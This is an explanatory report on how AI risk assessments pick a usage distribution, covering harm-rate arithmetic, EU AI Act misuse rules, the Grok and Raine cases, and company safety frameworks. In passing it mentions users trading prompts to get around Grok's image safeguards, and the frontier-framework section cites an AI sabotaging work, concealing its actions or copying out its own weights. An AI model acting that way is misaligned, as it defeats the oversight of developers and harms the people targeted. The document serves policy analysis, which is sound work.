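# Which usage distribution should AI risk assessments be conditioned on?

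## What does it mean to base a risk assessment on a usage distribution?

An AI risk assessment is an estimate of how much harm an AI system may do and how likely that harm is. Companies that build large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make these assessments before they release a new model, and governments increasingly expect them. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 call for them, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that both laws leave the method largely unspecified.

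Assessors still have to decide whose use of the system to assess. One person asks a model to tidy a spreadsheet, another asks the same model for a hundred fake restaurant reviews, and a small group spends a week trying to get its help with breaking into a hospital's network. Assessors who each looked at only one of these cases would form different opinions of how dangerous the model is.

A usage distribution describes who uses a system, for what, with which tools and how often, giving each kind of use as a share of the whole. Software engineers had the idea decades before chatbots. At AT&T Bell Labs, Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, called it an operational profile, a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used", and advised teams to divide their effort among a program's functions based on use. According to *The Operational Profile*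 (Musa, 1996), the aim was to make tests resemble real use so that the measured reliability would indicate reliability in the field. Reliability engineers were mostly concerned with accidental failures, but some users of language models try to make them fail, and a sample of everyday traffic contains very few of these users.

### A harm rate needs a setting

A harm rate is the share of trials that end in a harmful output or action. A trial can be one reply, one conversation or one complete attempt at an attack, and the rate means little unless the assessor specifies which.

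This rate is more like a car's accident rate, which depends on who drives, where and how far, than a fixed property of the model such as its size. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, formally define AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period, calculated by multiplying the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The probabilities depend on both the system's behaviour and its surroundings, so the risk cannot be a property of "an AI model considered in isolation".

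Users are the most obvious part of those surroundings. If a chatbot is moved from the open internet to a firm's internal network, most of the people who would attack it can no longer reach it. Tools matter too, because a model that can run code and send email can do more than one that only produces text. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues study whole systems, including the tools, the interface and the scaffolding, which is the software around a model that lets it work through a task in steps. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, likewise treats one "model" as a family of versions with different tools and protections.

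Those protections are the safeguards: training the model to refuse some requests, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), a founding paper of modern risk analysis, expresses risk as hazard divided by safeguards. Its example of a hazard is the ocean, which is very risky to cross in a rowboat but not in a liner.

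The number of attempts also matters. Suppose an attacker succeeds in 30% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success is 83% after five attempts and 97% after ten. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure and developers suspend accounts, but the success rate per attempt and the success rate per attacker can still be very different.

Assessors get these rates in several ways. In an evaluation, they give the model a structured set of prompts or tasks and score its responses. In red-teaming, people or other AI systems act as attackers and search for failures that a fixed test would miss. Both methods depend on elicitation, the assessor's effort to bring out what a model can do or tends to do, for instance by giving it better tools, more computing time or extra training. Weak elicitation produces low rates that reflect the assessor's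 limited effort as much as the model's behavior.

### Typical use, foreseeable misuse and the worst case

Most assessments take one of three kinds of use as their basis. This choice is the framing.

Typical use is the mix of requests that a deployed system receives, with each request counted as often as it occurs. This mix includes misuse and attacks.

Foreseeable misuse is use that falls outside a system's intended purpose but that a person with ordinary knowledge of human behaviour would predict. The intended purpose is the use the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. For example, students hand in a chatbot's essay as their own, and people with chest pain consult a writing assistant. Misuse like this takes no skill and often involves no ill will. The AI Act has its own legal definition of the term, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi,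 Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

Worst-case adversarial use is the most harmful use that an attacker with stated skill, access and resources could achieve. The assessor must state these limits because an attacker with unlimited means can achieve anything. They do so in a threat model, which sets out who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they have access to. For example, in its provisions on securing models, the European Commission describes one class of outside attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

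### Adding up harm, or taking the maximum

Safety engineers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites ISO/IEC Guide 51, the root of many international product-safety standards, for that definition. With a usage distribution in hand, the definition turns into a sum:

**expected harm = the sum, over all classes of use, of (number of uses × harm rate in that class × severity)**

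Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same structure for deliberate misuse. For each route to harm, they multiply the attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success, and then add up the routes. They also subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. A further multiplier accounts for how the developer releases the model. It equals 1 for public access through the developer's own servers and less than 1 for access restricted to trusted users. It can exceed 1 when anyone may download the model, since people can then copy it and remove its safeguards. They label the values they put into the formula as illustrative guesses.

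The harm rate is only one term in such a sum. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine scenarios of AI-assisted cyberattack with four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the level without AI, and no single factor explained most of the increase. The exact figures are tentative, but they are a reason not to treat a success rate as the whole risk.

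A worst-case assessment asks for a maximum:

**worst case = the largest value of (chance of success × severity) among all uses that the stated attacker could reach**

The answer no longer depends on the number of uses, so it is the same whether one such attacker appears in a year or ten thousand appear in a day.

### One service, four percentages

A hypothetical service shows how far apart these figures can be. It handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 99% are ordinary, 0.99% are foreseeable misuse and 0.01% are determined attacks. Each attack conversation counts as one complete attempt. A successful attack is weighted as 100 times as harmful as a harmful outcome from ordinary use or foreseeable misuse.

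| Class of use | Conversations a day | Harm rate | Harmful outcomes a day | Severity weight | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,000,000 | 0.001% | 990 | 1 | 990 |
| Foreseeable misuse | 990,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 1 | 9,900 |
| Determined attack | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 | 100 | 300,000 |
| All use | 100,000,000 | 0.014% | 13,890 | | 310,890 |

The company that runs the service can truthfully report that 0.001% of ordinary conversations end in harm. A consumer group can report a rate of 1% when people misuse the service in predictable ways, and a security firm can report that attackers succeed in 30% of attempts. An auditor with access to all the logs will find an overall rate of 0.014%. All four figures are accurate, but they cover different sets of conversations, so anyone who hears only one of them will be misled.

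A reader who sees only the 0.001% rate for ordinary use can't tell that 93% of the harmful outcomes happen outside it. A reader who sees only the 30% rate for attacks may think the service fails almost a third of the time, when attacks make up one conversation in 10,000. The 1% rate for misuse doesn't show that misuse causes 71% of the harmful outcomes but only about 3% of the harm by weight. The overall rate of 0.014% would be the same for a service with no attackers and 13,890 minor harms a day, although that service would do less than a twentieth of the weighted harm.

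Typical use means the whole mix of use as it occurs, so the figure for typical use is 0.014%. The 0.001% figure covers only ordinary users, so a developer who calls it "typical" leaves out everyone who behaves badly.

Suppose the same model is deployed on a company's internal network, where 99.99% of conversations are ordinary, 0.01% are misuse and none are attacks. If the harm rate in each class stays the same, the overall rate falls to about 0.0011%, roughly one-twelfth of the previous figure, even though the model is unchanged.

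Attack overtakes misuse as the largest source of harm once a successful attack is more than 3.3 times as bad as the average misuse outcome, so the ranking doesn't depend on the exact severity weight of 100, although the total does. Kaplan and Garrick disliked multiplying likelihood by severity because it makes a rare disaster equal to a frequent nuisance whenever the products match, and the two are "clearly not the same thing at all". They preferred to define risk as a list of scenarios, with the likelihood and severity of each. By that definition, the rows of the table are the risk, and the total of 310,890 is a convenient summary of them.

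### Does use determine risk, or does capability?

Researchers disagree about how much the present pattern of use should count. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, by Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM (2025), calls use "the primary determinant of possible risks". If a model occasionally invents something when it summarises a document, such errors may hardly matter to someone summarising a film review for their own amusement, but they may matter a great deal if the document is a legal contract, even at the same error rate. The framework therefore has the assessor specify the use (analysing videos of job interviews, say) and its context, such as who operates the system and who sees the output, and identify the relevant risks from these. Older AI hardly needed this step, because a team typically built each model for one problem, so governing the model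 meant governing its use.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in March 2024, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can properly ask a safety question without naming a context. Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. A phishing email is an ordinary email made malicious by its linked page or attachment, which the model has no access to, so the only model that reliably refuses to write phishing emails is one that refuses to write emails. They applied similar reasoning to biological weapons, where they thought the hard steps were in the laboratory and the information was already online. Their point about missing context still holds, but the argument about biological weapons depends on what the models of early 2024 could add, and models have changed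 enormously since.

Others think a severe capability matters regardless of how people currently use it. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), takes a mild version of this view. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others around it, and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, makes a stronger case in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Before a model is released, someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could act against its developer's intentions while working inside the company. An assessment based on public use would put the harm at zero, because the model has no public users yet. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before they use a model widely themselves.

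McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observe in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather, while people who work on the most advanced AI models tend to ask what a model could do beyond any one application. Each approach has a known weakness. Assessing a system in one context is a poor fit for risks that stay with a model from one use to the next, and Piorkowski and colleagues accept that some do, such as a tendency to invent facts. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when developers set their limits by capability alone, they capture the possibility of harm but often neglect outside factors, such as which attackers exist.

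Both camps could accept the expected-harm formula, but they disagree about whether anyone knows the number of uses well enough to multiply by it. Suppose that word of a working attack on the invented service spreads, and attacks rise from 0.01% to 0.1% of uses in a week. Successful attacks go from 3,000 to 30,000 a day, and the weighted harm rises almost tenfold, to about 3 million. The attack success rate is still 30%, but last week's usage distribution is now badly wrong.

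## What is foreseeable misuse, and where does the law draw the line?

A company can predict many of the ways people will misuse its product, even if it can't say how often they will. Chairs are made for sitting, but people predictably stand on them to change light bulbs. A chair that collapses under a standing adult is badly designed, even if the leaflet warns against standing on it.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, the product-safety guide behind the usual definition of risk, describes reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A note extends this to all types of users, including children, elderly people and people with disabilities, so a manufacturer cannot plan only for careful adults.

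Makers of medical devices follow a more detailed procedure under ISO 14971, their risk-management standard. The manufacturer writes down the device's intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm from each. If it can't estimate a probability, it lists the possible consequences and works from those. Once the device is on the market, the manufacturer collects reports about it and reopens the analysis when they contain something new. Foreseeable misuse can be deliberate, as when a nurse silences an infusion pump's alarm because it has been going off all night, which the manufacturer could have foreseen.

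European lawmakers wrote a similar definition into a 2006 machinery directive and brought the idea into the AI Act in 2024. Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is the use "intended by the provider, including the specific context and conditions of use", as the provider's materials describe it. Under Article 3(13), reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that departs from this purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The reference to other systems goes beyond Guide 51. For example, a tool that screens job applications might behave differently when applicants' AI agents start submitting them, even though nobody set out to misuse it.

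The definition is partly circular because it defines foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable behaviour, and the Act does not define "reasonably foreseeable". One of the Act's recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but create no duties) uses the product-safety wording about readily predictable behaviour. AI providers therefore have to take a test that engineers developed for products like ladders and power tools and apply it to software that will attempt almost any request.

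### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 applies to providers of high-risk systems, the group on which the Act places its strictest duties short of a ban. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. Throughout the system's life, the provider must:

1. identify and analyse the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
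2. estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse;
3. evaluate other risks that emerge from data gathered after release;
4. adopt measures to manage these risks.

The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or through adequate technical information.

The law treats misuse less strictly than intended use. The provider must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that it sets in advance. The thresholds must suit the intended purpose, and Article 9 has no equivalent requirement for misuse. According to the same recital, providers should not have to train the system further to address foreseeable misuse, although lawmakers encourage it. This is a large concession for language models, because refusal training is one of their main safeguards. Deliberate attacks on a system's security mostly fall under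 Article 15, which requires resilience against unauthorised people who exploit its weaknesses.

Providers do not have to comply with Article 9 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left Article 9 and both definitions unchanged but postponed the high-risk duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers delayed the duties partly because the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards that providers would follow. By October those bodies had published one, on quality management.

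### When does a use count as intended?

Article 9 covers only high-risk systems, so providers first have to work out whether theirs is one. For most software, that depends on the intended purpose, which the provider defines. A provider could therefore try to avoid the duties by selling a general-purpose system and forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would largely close that route. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. This applies particularly when the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. "Merely asserting" an exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the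 provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. Limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

Suppose a company advertises a chat assistant for "any task at work", and a restaurant manager uses it to rank job applicants. Under the draft, ranking applicants is part of the assistant's intended purpose, so the assistant is high-risk even if its terms of service forbid hiring decisions. Now suppose the manager pastes the same applications into a recipe assistant whose maker describes it everywhere as a cooking tool and excludes other uses. Perhaps the maker could have predicted this, but that alone does not make hiring part of the assistant's intended purpose, because, as the European Commission notes, foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. However, the manager may take on the provider's duties, as can anyone who changes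 a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

Under this reading, much of what people predictably do with a general-purpose chatbot is intended use. Misuse becomes a narrower category, mainly what the provider has clearly ruled out but people do anyway. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which a voluntary Code of Practice spells out.

The draft may still change. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

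### Grok and the "bad actors"

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI let all users of its chatbot Grok generate and edit images. Grok is built into X, Musk's social network, and people soon used it there to undress women and children in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The same group estimated from a random sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days, nearly two-thirds of all the images it made there. Some of those images will have been of consenting or imaginary adults, so the share of misuse was below two-thirds, but misuse was clearly no longer marginal.

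Reuters reported in January 2026 that civil-society groups had warned the company in a 2025 letter that its image tools were close to causing a flood of non-consensual deepfakes.

Since then, the dispute has largely been about which kind of use this was. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports that Virginia and Oregon sued several Musk companies on 23 November under their consumer-protection laws. Grok's maker, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames "bad actors" who found ways to misuse the tool, and says it acted promptly to tighten its protections. Virginia's attorney general argues that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". As evidence, the state cites the marketing of a "spicy mode" and published instructions telling Grok to "assume good intent". It also alleges that users openly traded prompts for getting around the limits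 Grok did have, and that the companies were slow to respond.

In the AI Act's terms, Virginia is close to alleging an intended purpose, because promotional material counts towards one. The company describes something closer to an attack. Foreseeable misuse fits most of the reported behaviour better than either. Grok's makers did not ask people to undress strangers, but a user needed only a photograph and a few words to do it. Users who traded workarounds made more effort, but anyone could paste the text they shared.

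No court has settled the matter. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and would have to prove the number of violations at trial. In a separate case, women whom Grok users had depicted in sexual situations filed a proposed class action, and a federal judge in California refused to pause it or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

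### Foreseeable misuse becomes a ban

The EU responded to this kind of abuse by adding a prohibition to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. The prohibition applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), and carries a maximum fine of €35 million, according to Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect with fines up to* (2026).

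This law bars providers from selling a system intended to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bars them from selling a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that can be achieved without significant technical modification of the system. Providers must also correct misuse they observe or that others report to them, so their duty grows as they learn of more misuse.

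In the recital that explains the ban, the European Parliament and Council include foreseeable attempts to get around safeguards, again provided that these need no significant technical modification. A provider should therefore expect users to reword requests to get past a filter, but probably need not expect them to download a model and retrain it to remove its protections. The boundary depends on the effort involved and has little to do with the user's motives, which makes it more useful to an assessor, because a tester can measure how much work it takes to get a prohibited image but can't measure future users' motives.

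The ban may be hard to enforce at first. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

### What large platforms have to assess

A different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), already required X to consider misuse. Article 34 of the DSA requires the largest online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess their "systemic risks" every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

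Under Article 34, the platform must consider risks from the design of its service and from how people use it, whatever its intended purpose. These risks include the spread of illegal content and "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. The platform must also analyse whether intentional manipulation adds to these risks, for instance through fake accounts or automated exploitation. It must take into account the severity and probability of each risk, which requires at least a rough idea of frequency.

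X had published three annual reports under these rules, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok as a risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have covered it. One report described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". On the protection of minors, the reports mostly covered age checks and children's access to the platform, and paid much less attention to children who appear in images. The European Commission opened an investigation into Grok under the DSA in January 2026 and had not finished it by early December.

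### OpenAI's misuse defence in *Raine*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI argued that if anything could be said to have caused the death, it was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It pointed to its terms of use, which required under-18s to have a parent's consent and prohibited users from seeking help to harm themselves or bypassing safeguards. It added that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

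OpenAI's list combines several different claims. A use can be unauthorised and unintended because the company's documents rule it out, yet still be foreseeable. Under California's standard jury instructions on product liability, a manufacturer that blames misuse must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable. A breach of the terms of use would not be enough to meet that test. The family's complaint bears on foreseeability because it alleges that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

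More families have since sued OpenAI. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company in San Francisco. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), the families do not yet know whether they can hold OpenAI legally responsible.

OpenAI makes a related argument in Florida, where a woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's position that it could not have known what he planned. That may be a good defence in a lawsuit about one man's crime, but it would be a poor argument in a risk assessment. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can be confident that some will turn violent, even though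 it cannot predict which ones, and it can test how the model responds to people like them.

### Hindsight, imagination and missing numbers

Assessing foreseeable misuse has a major advantage because a provider cannot exclude a risk from the assessment by forbidding the conduct that causes it. X's rules and OpenAI's terms both prohibited the conduct at issue, and people did it anyway. An assessment that covered only intended purpose would have missed the misuse in both cases.

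Deciding what was foreseeable is harder, particularly once something has gone wrong. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Most of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Others were told that the city had declined the precaution and that a flood had followed, and most of them called the decision negligent. Courts and regulators, like the second group, nearly always judge AI misuse after the harm has happened. The warnings about Grok are valuable evidence because they predate the harm and so can't have been influenced by hindsight.

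What a company foresees also depends on how many people it has looking for misuse. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, when the chatbot was growing toward an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. A team that small will not think of everything that so many people might try. A legal standard of *reasonable* foresight is meant to prevent companies from benefiting from their failure to anticipate misuse, but it usually takes effect after the harm, when a regulator or jury decides what the company should have anticipated.

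Even a complete list of foreseeable misuses doesn't show how common each one is. Two misuses can be equally predictable even if one occurs in one of every hundred conversations and the other in one of every ten million. Calculating expected harm requires those shares, and knowing that a misuse is foreseeable doesn't provide them. The people who warned about Grok correctly predicted what users would do with it, but X could not tell from their warnings whether to expect a few hundred images or a few million.

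Usage data can supply some of what is missing. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported that month. The estimate came too late to show what OpenAI should have expected before Adam Raine's death, but later assessors can use it, and no chatbot developer can now plausibly call such conversations unforeseeable. Incident records help in the same way, and because they are dated, they also help a court separate what a company knew from what became obvious only afterwards.

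These records describe products that already exist. When xAI launched image editing, it had no usage logs for the feature, although the many "nudify" apps already online were a fair guide to how people would use it. A developer that lets anyone download its model may never see any usage logs.

Companies can also have the evidence and fail to use it. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of misjudging the severity and probability of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission found that Meta had not sufficiently assessed tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos of public figures who appear to recommend an investment. Meta had identified the risk itself, and the risk stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports. The findings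 are provisional and Meta can contest them. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

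## Which users and attackers do frontier safety frameworks tell developers to assume?

Frontier safety frameworks set out how companies that build the most capable AI models plan for rare and severe harms, such as an engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid. The companies also plan for common harms that take little skill to cause, such as scam advertisements and faked nude photographs. Each framework lists the dangers the developer will test for, the test results that would worry it and the safeguards it would then need. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one.

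The results of these tests depend heavily on which users the developer assumes. A model that doesn't help a student may greatly help a team of trained biologists, and a model that refuses both may still answer someone who knows how to get past its refusals.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The most detailed public instructions are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Every developer that signs the Code must assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how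 the harm might happen, tests the model, estimates the harm's probability and severity, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Appendix 3.2 requires testers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" in the scenario, and to match the expected context of use, including the tools and scaffolding of any product the developer plans to build on the model. Suppose the scenario is a criminal gang attacking hospital networks, and the developer plans to sell the model as a coding agent. The testers must work at least as hard as the gang would at prompting and retraining the model, and they must let it run commands as the finished product will. If they tested only a bare chatbot, they would miss much of what the gang could do.

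Ordinary customers therefore affect the test in Appendix 3.2 only through the tools they will have. The test does not depend on what share of them will use those tools for each purpose.

The developer writes the scenario that determines how strong the assumed attacker is. A signatory whose scenarios include only amateurs can meet the matching requirement with much less effort than one whose scenarios include a professional gang, so anyone who reads the results also needs to read the scenarios.

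Appendix 3.3 requires Signatories to test safeguards under adversarial pressure, and to test them more thoroughly the more the decision to release depends on them. A developer who argues that filters make a model with extensive biology knowledge safe must therefore test those filters more thoroughly than one who argues that its model has too little biology knowledge to be dangerous. Both must consider whether people have already got around the safeguards and how likely the safeguards are to weaken in future.

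The signatory then compares the results with risk tiers set in advance. Under Measure 4.1, it must define these tiers by the model's capabilities, and it may add other criteria, such as the model's tendencies or a risk estimate. It must also leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements in capability and safeguards that people bypass. For example, if a developer thinks a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of the tasks in a hacking test, it might set its limit at 45%, because outsiders may get more out of the model than its own testers did. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

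The attacker mentioned earlier, with ten experienced professionals and a budget of €1 million, comes from a separate part of the Code, which covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Developers must also protect the weights from insiders, which under the Code include AI models that might copy themselves out. A signatory can therefore assume a quite different attacker when it tests its security against theft than when it tests its chatbot.

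### Anthropic's actors, from science graduates to states

The Code leaves the choice of attacker to each developer. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, names specific actors for each of its four thresholds.

A model reaches the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic thinks the developer of such a model should make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights. The safeguards should be hard to get around reliably and for long.

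For new weapons with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19, the assumed actor is a well-resourced team. Anthropic's example is a team that has millions of dollars and includes recent PhDs from leading universities. The team lacks one of the world's top specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds, and a model reaches the threshold if it can take that specialist's place. The safeguards then have to withstand a team with money and staff.

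A third threshold concerns sabotage by the AI system itself, so it doesn't require a human attacker. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some ability to act on their own and conceal what they are doing. The same model could therefore fall below the threshold when used to help with homework and above it when used to write an AI company's training code.

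The fourth threshold is for AI that automates research, including research on AI. At this threshold, Anthropic wants the developer's argument to cover every user, "including those backed by top-tier states", and malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

Anthropic said in a securities filing of 10 November that it had reached this last threshold (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, and did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold by itself.

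However, Anthropic has not promised to make the argument about state-backed users. Its policy recommends that the whole industry do so, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone, because developers with weaker protections might then set the pace. The original 2023 policy was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level.

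Anthropic has tested its safeguards against weaker opponents than states. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, which the company marked as complete in October 2026, of building an internal red-teaming method at least as good as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways past its safeguards. The comparison covered filters against biological weapons. Anthropic hopes this kind of work will eventually keep it ahead of state-sponsored teams, but beating bounty participants is only indirect evidence that it could.

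### OpenAI's novices and experts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to a "novice", someone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to equipment that completes the whole process without human intervention. The cybersecurity levels mostly describe what the model can do, such as carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, with little about the attacker's skill. A person needs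 hardly any skill to start a model that can carry out such an attack alone.

OpenAI tries to measure everything the assumed adversary could get out of a model. Its testers use the highest settings, the best available scaffolding and a version that almost never refuses. If the company plans to release the weights, it may also retrain the model, since attackers could do the same. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

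OpenAI assesses safeguards separately. To show that malicious users can't cause severe harm, it can argue that they won't get past the model's refusals, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that the people with access can be trusted. The last argument is a claim about the usage distribution, because limiting access to trusted people makes the model safer by changing who uses it.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework (PF) requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no figure for what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the text, says the sections on safeguards generally don't mention a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". Without a stated level, two companies could apply the same wording to the same model and reach opposite decisions.

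In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for halting further development at this level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI said that Astra required stronger ones. The company was already rewriting the framework by then, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so its assumptions about attackers may change.

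OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the EU Code and California law and published in May 2026. It has a risk tier for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks in the Code. The *Preparedness Framework* had dropped persuasion a year earlier because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and left it to usage policies and misuse investigations. The two documents were written to cover different kinds of harm, and the model's ability to persuade people did not change between them.

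### Google DeepMind and NIST

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) uses "critical capability levels". For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the assumed attackers have low to medium resources. A model reaches the critical level if its help to them would add to expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on how many people attempt an attack, so this definition requires an estimate of likelihood, at least in principle. The company also runs early-warning tests, which should alert it before a model reaches a critical level and so serve a similar purpose to the Code's safety margin.

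In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), its voluntary guidance for developers in general. A year later, NIST had not issued a final version. The guidance covers only deliberate misuse. It asks developers to work out who might misuse a model and how, and to consider marginal risk, which is the harm that the model adds to what those people could do anyway.

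The company frameworks also need a baseline for comparison, and they choose different ones. OpenAI uses what a novice could do with the tools of 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic compares its models with the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date keeps the standard from weakening each time a competitor releases something dangerous, but it also means that a model can cross a threshold even if it adds nothing to what attackers can already get elsewhere.

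| Framework | Attackers assumed | Part played by ordinary use | Safeguards | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
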